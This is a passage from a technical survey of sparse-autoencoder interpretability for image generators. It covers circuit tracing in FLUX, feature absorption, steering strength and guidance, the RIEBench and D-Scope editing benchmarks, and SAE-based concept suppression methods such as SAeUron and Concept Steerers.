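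This target may be too easy to meet for small objects. If an object covers 10% of the positions, a classifier that labels every position "outside" is right 90% of the time. If the full classifier is 94% accurate, the target is only 89.3%, so a classifier using one useless feature would meet it by labeling every position "outside". Baker reports ordinary accuracy, but a measure that gives equal weight to the positions inside and outside the object would avoid the problem.

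ESSI's main advantage is that it needs less computation. It takes about 28 trillion arithmetic operations per concept, compared with 56 quadrillion for CASL, which trains an extra mapping on top of the SAE, and 250 quadrillion for SAeUron. SAeUron needs so many because it tries 56 combinations of feature count and removal strength and generates pictures to score them.

ESSI used 9,000 times less computation than SAeUron. Two older methods that select features with classifiers used about as much computation as ESSI in Baker's comparison, so most of the reduction comes from not generating pictures during the search. ESSI removed objects better when Baker generated pictures to choose the strength, but this added about 31 quadrillion operations, leaving ESSI with roughly one-eighth of SAeUron's computation. Even then, SAeUron removed objects better than ESSI.

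D-Scope is more convenient for trying many queries on one dictionary, because each new query needs only a text embedding, while ESSI needs new pictures and masks for each concept. But ESSI compares areas with and without the object in the same picture, so it is less likely to select a feature for something that often appears near the object, such as the grass around a horse.

### Tracing what drives a feature

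With the methods described so far, researchers look at pictures to find out what a feature responds to. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov instead trace which earlier features and words make it active. An SAE decomposes activations at one place in the network, but it doesn't show how a feature there affects later ones through the MLPs in between. The researchers therefore replace each MLP with a transcoder, which predicts the MLP's output from its input, so they can follow the connections between features through the transcoders.

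FLUX.1 starts with 19 blocks that process text and image positions separately and let them exchange information through attention. Another 38 blocks then process both together. Mazur and colleagues trained transcoders for both the text and image streams in the first 16 blocks of FLUX.1 [schnell]. At three blocks they also trained SAEs with the same design on the MLP outputs. With similar numbers of active features, the transcoders' errors were about the same as the SAEs' or slightly lower.

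To trace a feature, they run the model once on a prompt and hold the attention weights and normalisation factors at the values from that run. They replace each MLP with its transcoder and add back whatever the transcoder missed. With the set of active features also fixed, the calculation is linear, and the target feature's value before its activation function is an exact sum of contributions plus a constant. An earlier feature $i$ contributes

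$$A_i = z_i\,\big(g \odot m\big)^\top f_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the earlier feature's activation and $f_i$ is its decoder direction. The vector $m$ holds the factors by which FLUX scales the MLP's output, and $g$ measures how much the target's value changes with the residual stream at that point. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

FLUX often draws a red sign when given the prompt "a white stop sign". The target here is an image feature for red. To use made-up numbers, suppose a text feature for "stop sign" has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.9, so it contributes 3.6. Another for "white" has an activation of 3 and a weight of −0.7, so it contributes −2.1. The total is 1.5, so the red feature is active despite the prompt. Mazur and colleagues found that features linking the object to red outweighed those for the colour in the prompt.

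They repeat the calculation for the most influential sources to build a graph that leads back to the prompt, then remove the weaker connections. One graph takes up to 1,000 backward passes, or about 40 minutes on an H100 GPU. In the finished graph, earlier features account for 84% of the target feature's value if the target is in the text stream, but only 46% if it is in the image stream. For image features, another 30% comes from errors, 12% from the model's inputs, and the rest is lost when weak connections are dropped. A graph for an image feature therefore leaves much of the cause unidentified. It also shows how information passed through attention, but not why the model attended to one word rather than another.

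Across 20 image features, the text stream's share of influence fell from 90% at the first of four denoising steps to 5% at the last. Consistent with this, suppressing text features for "cat" in the first two steps removed the cat from 72% of pictures, while suppressing them in the last two steps never removed it. A text feature can therefore keep the same label throughout generation but lose its influence halfway through. FLUX.1 [dev], the version that needs more steps, showed the same shift. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the text stream's share fell only to 36%.

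The graphs also revealed features that do something their labels would not suggest. One text feature was most active on the word "dog" and would normally be labeled "dog", but its strongest connections suppressed cat features. Steering this feature against its usual direction never changed a dog into a cat in 36 pictures. Suppressing the ordinary dog features produced one cat. Doing both at lower strengths produced a cat in 36% of pictures. Because the strengths differed, these tests don't isolate the effect of the cat-suppressing feature, but they suggest that it contributes.

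For "a baseball bat on a table", the graph included features active on related words such as "glove" and "batter", but not on the bat itself, so a search based only on activation at the object's name would have missed them. Suppressing these features left a plain wooden stick. Mazur and colleagues tested 16 prompts with three starting noises each. Suppressing the related features kept the object's shape but removed its identity in 88% of pictures, compared with 27% when they suppressed the features for the object.

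In the most careful comparison, they tried to correct unwanted colours in 30 pictures for each of eight prompts. They suppressed the same target feature every time, usually with three others, and changed only how they chose those three. An annotator who didn't know the method labelled the pictures.

| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| none | 36.2% | 0.8% |
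| target only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| target and the three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| target and the three that differ most from a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| target and the three most often active with it | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| target and three from the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

Features chosen with the graph did better on colour than features that are often active together with the target, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also destroyed fewer objects, and 30 of their 33 failures of this kind came from one prompt, "a blue strawberry on a white plate". Tracing may therefore help to choose features, but counting which features are active together works almost as well and takes much less compute.

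Mazur and colleagues found their examples by inspecting about 2,000 features, building about 150 graphs and pursuing those that suggested a hypothesis they could test. The interventions support the examples they chose, but nobody knows how often the graph of a randomly chosen feature would be as informative.

### Splitting, absorption and unstable dictionaries

All of these methods are easiest to use when one feature corresponds to one concept, but often it doesn't. In DifFRACT, a named feature often stood for a group of two to six features that were active on the same words. Researchers call this splitting, and it makes single features look weak because suppressing one of six leaves the other five active.

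Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a dachshund's activation is $d + e$, where $d$ is a direction that all dogs share and $e$ is specific to dachshunds. A dictionary with separate features for $d$ and $e$ uses two of its k active features to represent this activation. A single feature for $d + e$ would free one of them, so training can favour the combined feature, which leaves the general dog feature inactive on dachshunds. The label "dog" still looks right because the general feature's top images all show dogs.

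The top images can't reveal such gaps. To find them, researchers would have to collect pictures of many kinds of dog and look for those where the feature is inactive. Researchers have studied absorption mainly in language models and seem not to have measured it in image generators.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, measured how much the features that SAEs find in the vision encoders DINOv2 and SigLIP depend on the SAE's random seed. Li trained five SAEs with different seeds in each of three settings, and matched each sampled feature to the one in every other SAE with the most similar decoder direction, using each feature only once. Li then removed the feature and, separately, its match, and compared how the encoder's output changed. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

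Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the setting. None passed when Li shuffled the matches or used an SAE with random decoder directions. The matches are therefore much better than chance, but many features have no counterpart that does the same thing.

Similar directions are not enough, because two features can point the same way and be active in different places. Li measures the difference between what two features add to the layer by

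$$\text{error} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where $r$ compares the overall strength of their activations, $c$ is the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, and $\rho$ measures how similar their activations are across image positions. With equal strength ($r = 1$) and nearly the same direction ($c = 0.95$), but only partly matching positions ($\rho = 0.6$), the error is 0.86, far above the limit of 0.25. This check at a single layer predicted the result of the full test wrongly for at most 1.3% of pairs on the first set of test images. It would be inexpensive to run on a generator too.

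Li also wanted to know whether matched features keep the same name, but the available object annotations covered too few features to answer this. Until someone tests it on image generators, it is best to treat a label as describing a feature in one particular dictionary.

### Whether neurons would do

Neurons are part of the model itself, so they don't depend on a dictionary's random initialization. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are also easy to interpret. If so, much of this work may be unnecessary.

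Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as its two poles. *I Can See Everything*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the essay's preliminary estimates for the language model Qwen3-32B: about 90% of poles have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of neurons in the older GPT-2 XL in 2023, but now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. Mowshowitz warns against comparing the 1.7% and 90% figures directly to measure improvement.

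Cammarata thinks many neurons seemed to mix unrelated things because researchers described them with lists of nouns. One neuron in a language model was active on "pr", encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. The decoded addresses contained words with "pr", which explained that part of the apparent mixture. In image models, the common element may be a shape or pose that appears on many different objects. A prompt that asks for an object could miss it when labelling either neurons or SAE features.

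Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that understanding part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee understanding all of it, Hindustan Times reports. Neurons can also have combined effects that their individual labels don't reveal. The dog feature in DifFRACT shows that SAE features have the same problem.

Nobody seems to have repeated Cammarata's audit on an image generator. The nearest evidence is Shabalin and colleagues' comparison on FLUX.1, which favoured SAE features over neurons. But their labels came from a 2025 method that relied on the strongest activations and an older model. Cammarata blames weak tools of this kind for making neurons look unreadable. A better labeller might raise the neurons' scores more than the features', or raise both equally.

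Using neurons could also simplify circuit tracing. Arora and colleagues trace circuits in language models through the MLP neurons, without training a replacement for each MLP. Doing the same on FLUX.1 would avoid the transcoder errors that make up part of the unexplained share in DifFRACT's graphs. Baker also suggests that features may be less mixed than people assume and that SAEs may be unnecessary.

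## Steering with a feature and measuring its effect

A label describes the pictures in which a feature is active. To find out whether the feature also influences the picture, researchers change it during generation and keep the prompt and the starting noise the same. The basic edit adds the feature's decoder direction to the activations at chosen positions:

$$h'_p = h_p + \alpha\,m_p\,f_i$$

Here $h_p$ is the activation at image position $p$, $f_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$, and $\alpha$ is the strength. A negative strength suppresses the feature. The mask $m_p$ is 1 where the edit applies and 0 elsewhere. The rest of the network then runs as usual on the changed activations. Surkov and colleagues built SAEPaint, an app in which the user paints the mask onto the picture with a brush.

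### Mask, strength, layer and steps

A mask limits which activations change, but the effect can spread beyond the mask because later attention layers pass information between positions. Changing a down.2.1 feature alters nearly the whole picture, while the effect of an up.0.1 feature stays mostly where the feature is active. A small mask therefore works well for a texture in up.0.1, but it can't confine the effect of a composition feature in down.2.1 to one corner.

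There are several ways to set the strength, and each answers a slightly different question:

| Rule | Added at each masked position | Effect where the feature is inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | $\alpha f_i$ | adds the feature |
| Proportional | $\beta s_i f_i$ | none |
| Clamped | $(a - s_i)\,f_i$ | raises the feature to $a$ |

In this table, $s_i$ is the feature's activation at that position. The constant rule suits adding something the picture lacks, and the proportional rule suits changing something already there. The third rule comes from work on language models. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set a feature's activation to a fixed value $a$, decode, and add back the SAE's reconstruction error. The other terms cancel, so this is the same as adding $(a - s_i) f_i$ to the original activation.

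With the proportional rule, $\beta = -1$ removes the feature exactly. But many of Surkov and colleagues' pictures of features "turned off" use $\beta = -6$, which leaves the feature at minus five times its original value. A TopK SAE never produces negative activations, so these pictures show the effect of pushing in the opposite direction, not just of removing the feature. If the strings of lights disappear at $\beta = -6$, the feature influences them, but the generator might still draw them at $\beta = -1$.

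Steering strengths are also hard to compare between models because activations differ in size. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) measured an average activation length of 1,577 in one language model and 35 in another. A push of length 10 is under 1% of the first and nearly 30% of the second. Activation size can also vary within a model. In the first model, the average was 1,577 over the prompt but about 840 over the answer, so the same push was nearly twice as large relative to the activations during the answer.

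Xu and colleagues therefore express the strength relative to the typical activation:

$$h'_{t,p} = h_{t,p} + m_p\,\rho\,R(t)\,\hat u_i$$

The vector $\hat u_i$ is the decoder direction rescaled to length 1, and $R(t)$ is the typical length of an activation at denoising step $t$, which they measured on 200 unedited pictures. If the direction is perpendicular to the activation, a strength of $\rho = 0.15$ turns the activation by about 9 degrees, 0.3 by about 17 and 1 by 45. At the largest strength they tried, 1.5, the added vector is longer than a typical activation.

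Researchers usually edit the layer on which they trained the SAE. Xu and colleagues edit it at every denoising step. Editing only some steps can be gentler, but Tinaz and colleagues found that they could move objects only during the early steps.

### How guidance changes the strength

With classifier-free guidance, an edit can go into the run with the prompt, the run without it, or both. Suppose it shifts the noise estimate by $\delta_c$ in the prompted run and by $\delta_\varnothing$ in the other. Putting both shifts into the guidance formula, with guidance scale $s$, changes the combined estimate by

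$$\Delta\hat\epsilon = s\,\delta_c + (1-s)\,\delta_\varnothing$$

The second term has a negative weight whenever $s$ is above 1. If the feature has the same effect $\delta$ in both runs, this gives the shifts mentioned earlier: $\delta$ for adding it to both runs, $s\,\delta$ for adding it to the prompted run alone, and $(2s-1)\,\delta$ for adding it to the prompted run and subtracting it from the unprompted run. Subtracting it from the unprompted run alone gives $(s-1)\,\delta$, or $6.5\,\delta$ at a scale of 7.5.

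This derivation explains a result that Surkov and colleagues observed in SDXL but did not derive. When they tried to give an animal a tiger's coat by adding the feature to both runs, the stripes did not appear, even at twice the strength they used for the other edits. Adding the feature to the prompted run alone worked, and adding it there while subtracting it from the other run worked best. At a scale of 7.5, which Yeung and colleagues use for Stable Diffusion 1.5, these three edits would shift the estimate by $2\delta$, $7.5\delta$ and $14\delta$, respectively.

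The calculation holds only to first order, for a small edit at a single step. The two runs may respond differently to the same direction, and after one step both receive a noisy image that already contains part of the edit. It is still a useful starting point for moving a feature from SDXL Turbo, which runs without guidance, to SDXL. If the two runs get opposite edits and the guidance scale is 7.5, a strength that worked on SDXL Turbo may be about 14 times too large. Lowering the scale to 5 reduces the factor to 9, so anyone who changes the guidance scale should set the steering strength again.

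### RIEBench: moving features between two pictures

Hand-picked examples show that edits can work but not how often, so Surkov and colleagues built RIEBench, which tests edits on pairs of pictures generated from the same noise with slightly different prompts. One prompt might ask for "a cute little bunny with big eyes" and the other for a pig. The edit uses features from the pig picture, the source, to change the bunny picture, the target. It should make the bunny more like the pig without changing the rest of the picture.

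The procedure has four steps:

1. Generate both pictures with four-step SDXL Turbo and record the feature activations in the four blocks that have SAEs.
2. Mark the pig and the bunny with Grounded SAM2, a segmentation model that finds objects from a text description.
3. Average each feature's activation over the mask and over the denoising steps, then rank all features by how typical they are of the pig.
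4. Generate the bunny picture again, adding the top-ranked features at the pig's positions and subtracting the bottom-ranked ones at the bunny's.

The ranking compares each feature's share of the total activation in the two masks:

$$\gamma_i = \frac{s_i^{\text{src}}}{\sum_j s_j^{\text{src}}} - \frac{s_i^{\text{tgt}}}{\sum_j s_j^{\text{tgt}}}$$

If a snout feature accounts for 6% of the activation on the pig and 1% on the bunny, its score is 0.05. A feature for big eyes might account for 4% on both, so its score is zero and the edit leaves it out.

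The prompts come from PIEBench, a benchmark for image editing. Surkov and colleagues used nine of its categories: changing, adding or deleting an object, and changing content, pose, colour, material, background or style. They took the first 50 examples in each category and kept only those where both pictures showed the right content and the masks covered it correctly. This left 296 pairs, with 20 to 47 in each category.

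The steps vary with the kind of edit. When the two masks have different shapes, as in the colour and material examples, the edit inserts each feature's average activation throughout the target's mask, which loses the arrangement of features within the object. Style edits apply to the whole picture. For deletions, the method compares the object with the background of the same picture, then removes features typical of the object and adds ones typical of the background.

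Steering should raise the image's CLIP similarity to the source prompt while keeping LPIPS, the perceptual distance from the unedited target picture, low. Surkov and colleagues varied the strength and the number of features they moved, so each method has several points on a graph of CLIP similarity against LPIPS. The better method has higher CLIP similarity at the same LPIPS.

They compared SAE features with neurons in the same blocks and with a simple form of activation steering that uses no dictionary. This steering adds the source's whole block update inside the source mask and subtracts the target's update inside the target mask. SAE features gave the best results in every category except deletion.

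A common failure in deletions is that the object moves instead of disappearing. For example, Surkov and colleagues tried to remove the laptop from an image generated with the prompt "a lion in a suit sitting at a table with a laptop", and it reappeared elsewhere in the picture. This probably happened because the edited run still used the same prompt. The edit suppresses the laptop's features only within the mask, while cross-attention continues to supply the word "laptop" to every other position. Enlarging the mask, editing more blocks or changing the prompt might help, but RIEBench doesn't test these options.

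### What the comparison with plain activation steering means

Surkov and colleagues call the activation steering baseline "highly effective". Their method also turns into it as they move more features. Let $u$ be a block's update, $b$ the SAE's bias and $e$ its reconstruction error, so that the active features together add up to $u - b - e$. If every feature moves at strength 1 at a position inside both masks, the edit adds

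$$(u^{\text{src}} - b - e^{\text{src}}) - (u^{\text{tgt}} - b - e^{\text{tgt}}) = (u^{\text{src}} - u^{\text{tgt}}) - (e^{\text{src}} - e^{\text{tgt}})$$

The biases cancel, so the result is the activation steering edit, apart from reconstruction errors. A dictionary helps because the edit can change only the features that differ most. For example, it can give a bunny a pig's snout without also copying the pig's lighting and pose.

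The comparison with neurons is harder to judge. Each block has 51,200 neurons but only 5,120 features, so moving the same number of each transfers a different fraction of the block's activity. The rankings also differ, because every feature has a decoder direction of length 1, so its activation measures how much it adds to the block's update. For neurons, Surkov and colleagues rescaled the activations and ranked them by the size of the difference. This doesn't seem to account for how strongly each neuron affects the layers after it, and a ranking that did might narrow the gap.

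They present the results as curves, without intervals or a table of scores. When Yeung and colleagues later reused 290 of the prompt pairs for other experiments, the intervals for their steering scores were wide enough to cover most differences between SAE designs. Scores for a category with 20 or 30 pairs should be even less precise. The consistent lead in eight categories is good evidence that features help overall, but the lead in any one category could be partly due to chance.

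LPIPS over the whole picture also counts the intended change as damage. Changing the whole background alters more pixels than replacing a small object, so scores are hard to compare across categories of edit. Methods can still be compared within one category, but the score can't distinguish an edit that fully transforms the bunny from one that changes the bunny less and spoils the lawn.

### D-Scope: one feature from a text query

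RIEBench chooses features only after generating the source picture, so it doesn't show whether a user could find the right feature without a picture of the desired result. Xu and colleagues tested this with D-Scope, which chooses a single feature from a text query such as "red dress". They edited the residual stream at layer 14 of two one-step generators, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, using 15 dictionaries for each generator.

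Their benchmark has 1,000 cases, made up of 100 target concepts in ten contexts each. There are 20 concepts in each of five categories:

- colour, such as turning a green dress red
- material, such as turning a wooden chair into a metal one
- texture or pattern, such as adding stripes to a plain shirt
- local appearance, such as making straight hair curly
- local state or geometry, such as opening a closed umbrella

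In half of the contexts, the prompt doesn't specify the target attribute, as in "a single rose in a garden with morning dew" when the target is a rose in full bloom. In the other half, the prompt specifies a conflicting attribute, such as a closed bud, so the feature has to counteract the prompt.

A segmentation model marks the object in the unedited picture, and the edit applies only at those positions. Xu and colleagues measure the effect on the object separately from the effect on the rest of the picture. Region gain is the increase in SigLIP similarity between a crop around the object and the text query. Outside change is the LPIPS distance between the edited and unedited pictures, leaving out the object and a 12-pixel margin around it. Unlike RIEBench's LPIPS score, outside change doesn't count a thorough edit to the object as damage.

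They compare the features with two reference methods that have more information. One generates a picture from a prompt describing the edited scene. The other, called Oracle Dense, also generates that picture, then averages the activations over the object in both pictures and uses the difference as its steering direction. Oracle Dense is activation steering without a dictionary. The table gives averages over three random seeds. The outside change for the 15-dictionary rows is calculated from the published results for each dictionary.

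| Method | SANA-Sprint, region gain | SANA-Sprint, outside change | Nitro, region gain | Nitro, outside change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New prompt | 0.0379 | 0.393 | 0.0364 | 0.290 |
| Oracle Dense | 0.0388 | 0.147 | 0.0290 | 0.060 |
| Best dictionary, contrastive search | 0.0334 | 0.166 | 0.0226 | 0.054 |
| Average of 15 dictionaries, contrastive search | 0.0306 | 0.160 | 0.0199 | 0.052 |
| Average of 15 dictionaries, direct search | 0.0218 | 0.161 | 0.0179 | 0.058 |

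With the best dictionary, a single feature reached 86% of Oracle Dense's region gain on SANA-Sprint and 78% on Nitro. Xu and colleagues chose these dictionaries by their scores on the same benchmark, so the averages of 79% and 69% better indicate what a new user could expect. These averages are still good for one direction found from text alone.

Changing the prompt disturbed the rest of the picture far more than any steering method did. Single features were not consistently more local than the dense direction across the two generators. On SANA-Sprint, all 15 dictionaries produced a smaller region gain and more outside change than Oracle Dense. On Nitro, contrastive search produced a smaller region gain and less outside change than Oracle Dense, which might only mean that its edits were weaker.

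With every dictionary, contrastive search, which for example subtracts the embedding of "dress" from that of "red dress", gave a higher region gain than direct search, by an average of 40% on SANA-Sprint and 11% on Nitro. It reduced outside change with 14 of the 15 dictionaries on Nitro, but with only 8 of 15 on SANA-Sprint. Colours and textures were easier to change than local state and geometry, perhaps because the edit adds the same vector at every position, while opening an umbrella, for example, requires different changes at different positions.

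Having more features to choose from didn't reliably help. On Nitro, uncentered L1 tied for the best region gain, 0.0226, with only 1,583 searchable features, while mean-centered TopK had 18,189 and scored 0.0185. Three JumpReLU dictionaries had the fewest searchable features and did worst on both generators. Beyond a certain number of features, however, the gain depends on whether the search picks one that steers well.

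### Choosing the strength, and pushing too far

The way Xu and colleagues chose the strength biases the region gains upward. For each case and seed, they tried ten strengths from 0.05 to 1.5 and kept the one with the highest region gain. Even a useless feature would tend to score above zero under this rule. If its effect on the score were random, with a standard deviation of 0.01 and independent across strengths, the best of ten would average about 0.015. The real bias is probably smaller because neighbouring strengths give similar pictures. Still, the positive average gain for every dictionary is weak evidence that the features work.

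Picking the best strength also benefits Oracle Dense, but the percentages still aren't fair. Suppose the true gains were 0.020 for a feature and 0.030 for the dense direction, a ratio of 67%. If picking the best strength adds 0.010 to both, the ratio becomes 75%. SigLIP also finds the feature, chooses the strength and scores the result, so its errors can affect all three steps. A different model or a human judge should score the result.

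Jørgensen and Hansen used a fairer procedure for language models. For each feature, they chose a strength using some of its test instructions and reported the score on the others, repeating this with different splits. The same procedure could work for D-Scope's benchmark, which has ten contexts for each concept. Choosing the strength on five contexts and scoring the other five would show how well steering works when a user sets the strength in advance.

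The choice of $\rho$ matters because a stronger edit can do more damage without adding any benefit. Xu and colleagues use feature #5824 to make a dress red. At $\rho = 0.15$ the edit gives the desired result. At $\rho = 0.30$ the region gain is no higher, but the outside change has nearly doubled. Once the dress scores as red under SigLIP, making it redder can't raise the gain much, but the larger push still affects other positions through the later layers.

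Choosing the highest region gain can make this worse, because the rule uses outside change only to break ties. If the gain were 0.0300 at the lower strength and 0.0301 at the higher one, the rule would select the higher strength, doubling the damage for an improvement nobody could see. A better rule would choose the lowest strength that reaches, say, 95% of the best gain.

Both scores can miss damage to the object itself. A dress that has lost its folds and become a flat red patch may still match "red dress", and outside change doesn't measure the dress at all. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found a similar gap in the usual checks on steered text, which look for loops and abnormal lengths. In some cases, these checks detected no degeneration even though the variety of words had fallen to a third of normal. For images, a separate quality score inside the mask and a visual check of the pictures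 would help.

### Why a feature that detects something may not produce it

A feature's activation and its steering effect depend on different parts of the SAE. The encoder weights $w_i$ determine when the feature is active, while the decoder direction determines what an edit adds. To first order,

$$s_i \approx w_i \cdot (h - b), \qquad \text{change in the output} \approx \alpha\,J f_i$$

where $J$ describes how the rest of the network responds to a small change in the activation. Images that activate the feature strongly give information about $s_i$ but say nothing about $J$. If later layers hardly respond to $f_i$, the feature can detect an object perfectly and have almost no effect on the picture. It may also detect something that usually accompanies the object. A feature active on wet streets, for instance, might be a reliable sign of rain, but adding it could produce reflections under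 a clear sky.

Surkov and colleagues found both agreement and disagreement between what features detect and what they produce. For down.2.1, they had GPT-4o caption each feature based on the images that activated it. They then ran the generator with an empty prompt and only that feature turned on in the block. The captions had an average CLIP similarity of 0.21 to the images that activated the features most, 0.19 to the images made by steering, and 0.12 to random images. Most features in this block therefore seem to produce roughly what they detect.

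They couldn't do this for the other blocks because the captions weren't good enough, but smaller tests suggest a weaker match there. Of the nine most active up.0.0 features in their picture of a sloth at a party, three did not have the expected effect when changed, including one that was active on pavilions. The match also seems weaker for the mid.0 features, which have little effect on the image.

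Language model research gives more direct evidence of the gap. According to Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, Arad and colleagues found that features rarely score well both at detecting a concept and at producing it. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a feature in Qwen3-1.7B whose strongest examples were statements such as "as an AI, I don't have feelings". Without steering, such disclaimers appeared in 87.5% of answers to questions about the model's identity. Strengthening the feature made them less common, and they disappeared at the highest strength. At a middle strength, the model wrote like a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. Steering with a similar feature in Gemma 2 produced a cleaner switch, to a voice that spoke as "we". A search through 50 features in Qwen found no other coherent switch, but it doesn't show that switches are rare,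 because the strengths that changed Qwen's style had already degraded its text.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) reports a small test of the three features ranked highest for reasoning in Gemma 3 12B. Steering with one feature left the model's score on a mathematics benchmark at 26.7%, while steering with the other two lowered it to 20% and 10%. All three lowered its score on a science benchmark. According to the study, such scores are poor evidence of what a feature represents, because simple rewording can also change them.

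In 2025, Wu and colleagues found that simple baselines did better than SAEs on AxBench, a steering benchmark for language models. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that poor feature labels partly explain this result. They matched features with the tags that users had given to Stack Exchange posts, looking for features active on most posts with a tag and few without it. With these labels and a separate strength for each feature, SAE steering worked almost as well as LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, but less well than prompting.

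They also selected features partly by a measure of their effect on the output, but leaving out that measure made little difference. So a label based on a careful test of where a feature is active may predict the effect of steering better than Arad and colleagues' finding suggests. For image generators, such a test would use many pictures with and without the concept, rather than only the pictures that activate the feature most strongly. Daujotas, as well as Olson and colleagues, avoided the problem by naming features after the changes that steering produced.

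A comparison with random directions would also help show whether an edit depends on the chosen feature. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three features together, 7 of 72 answers contained placeholder text, including recipes and answers to other unrelated tasks. With random directions that distorted the activations by the same amount, only 6 of 2,400 answers contained it. But the random directions also reduced the variety of words by about a third, so they aren't a neutral baseline.

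Neither RIEBench nor D-Scope's steering benchmark includes a random-vector control, which would be easy to add. The control would use the same mask and strength, replace $f_i$ with a random vector of the same length, and choose the best of ten strengths in the same way. The resulting region gain would show how much of D-Scope's score comes from the feature and how much from trying ten strengths.

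## Suppressing unwanted concepts

Several research groups have used steering to stop a generator from drawing a particular object, art style, person or kind of explicit content. The generator should leave out the unwanted concept even when the prompt includes it, and all other images should stay the same. Either goal is easy to reach alone, since a generator that produces only grey squares never draws the concept and an unedited generator leaves other images unchanged. A removal score therefore means little without a retention score from the same test.

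The usual way to suppress a concept is to change the generator's weights, which can also damage concepts that should stay. SAE methods leave the weights unchanged and add a small block that edits activations during generation.

### SAeUron: reversing features inside the denoiser

Cywiński and Deja tested *SAeUron* on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of 20 objects in 50 styles that comes with its own fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They trained one SAE for objects and another for styles, each on a different cross-attention block in the upsampling path. The training data came from 81,600 prompts and all 50 denoising steps. To suppress a concept, the method works as follows:

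1. Generate pictures with and without the concept, and average each feature's activation over each group at every denoising step.
2. Score each feature by how much larger its share of the total activation is with the concept than without it, as RIEBench does for its two masks.
3. Select the features with the highest scores.
4. During a new generation, find the positions where a selected feature is more active than its overall average, and reverse it there.
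5. Decode the result, add back the SAE's reconstruction error and pass it to the next block.

The reversal replaces a feature's activation $s_i$ with

$$s_i' = \gamma\,\mu_i\,s_i$$

where $\gamma$ is negative and $\mu_i$ is the feature's average activation on pictures of the concept. If $\mu_i = 2$ and $s_i = 3$, then $\gamma = -1$ gives −6, where simple removal would give 0. For styles, Cywiński and Deja reversed one feature with $\gamma = -1$ every time. Objects needed separate tuning, with multipliers as large as −30.

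UnlearnCanvas scores the pictures with image classifiers. Removal is the share of pictures in which the classifier no longer recognises the requested concept. Retention is the share in which it still recognises the other objects and styles. The table compares SAeUron with three methods that change the generator's weights. ESD fine-tunes the generator away from the concept, UCE recalculates its cross-attention weights directly, and SalUn retrains only the weights that matter most for the concept. All figures except FID are percentages.

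| Method | Style removed | Other styles kept | Objects kept | Object removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 98.6 | 81.0 | 94.0 | 92.2 | 55.8 | 44.2 | 65.6 |
| UCE | 98.4 | 60.2 | 47.7 | 94.3 | 39.4 | 34.7 | 182.0 |
| SalUn | 86.3 | 90.4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 96.4 | 99.6 | 61.1 |
| SAeUron | 95.8 | 99.1 | 99.4 | 78.8 | 95.5 | 95.6 | 62.2 |

SAeUron is strong on styles, where it removed nearly as much as ESD and kept almost everything else. On objects, SalUn did better than SAeUron on all three measures. SAeUron adds 1.92% to generation time. It uses the same two SAEs for every concept, while most of the weight-editing methods need a separate edited model for each one.

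### Concept Steerers: subtracting a concept from the prompt

Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, edit the text instead. They trained a k-sparse autoencoder with 3,072 features and k = 32 on the tenth of the twelve layers in Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder. The user describes the unwanted concept in a few words. The text encoder and the SAE turn this description into feature activations $z_C$, and the method adds their decoded sum to the vectors $x$ of every prompt:

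$$x' = x + W_{\text{dec}}(\lambda\,z_C)$$

A negative $\lambda$ suppresses the concept. The edit uses every feature that the description activates, so there is no separate selection step. The formula applies the edit to every prompt, so a prompt for a bowl of fruit gets the same subtraction as one for a nude.

The main test was I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that contain no explicit words but often lead Stable Diffusion to produce inappropriate pictures. Kim and Ghadiyaram counted the pictures that a nudity detector flagged. They also tested four sets of adversarial prompts, and used ordinary captions from COCO to measure image quality and how well the pictures matched their prompts. MACE and RECE, like ESD, change the model's weights.

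| Method | Explicit pictures, I2P | Explicit pictures, hostile prompts | CLIP score, COCO | FID, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 17.8% | 87.1% | 31.3 | 16.7 |
| ESD | 2.87% | 16.5% | 30.2 | 18.2 |
| MACE | 1.51% | 1.7% | 28.7 | 16.8 |
| RECE | 0.72% | 11.4% | 30.2 | 17.7 |
| Concept Steerers | 0.36% | 4.3% | 30.8 | 18.7 |

Concept Steerers produced the fewest explicit pictures on I2P and matched ordinary captions better than the three weight-editing methods, but it had the highest (worst) FID. MACE resisted hostile prompts better. In a study with 22 people and 50 safe pictures, 44.7% of choices favoured the steered version and 44.9% the original. Steering increased the time to generate a picture from 3.02 to 3.16 seconds.

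The I2P result somewhat overstates the method's performance. Kim and Ghadiyaram trained the SAE on the I2P prompts themselves, and also used the I2P score to compare layers, dictionary sizes and strengths. The final 0.36% is about 17 pictures, compared with about 21 for the next-best method, which also leaves the weights unchanged. They also used a stronger setting for the hostile prompts ($\lambda = -0.7$) than for I2P ($\lambda = -0.5$), whereas someone deploying the method would have to pick one.

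### Interpret then Deactivate: keeping the shared features

A description of nudity also activates features for bodies and skin, which a portrait needs. Tian, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing*, try to spare such features. Their method, Interpret then Deactivate, uses an SAE on the eighth block of the same text encoder, with 524,288 features and k = 64:

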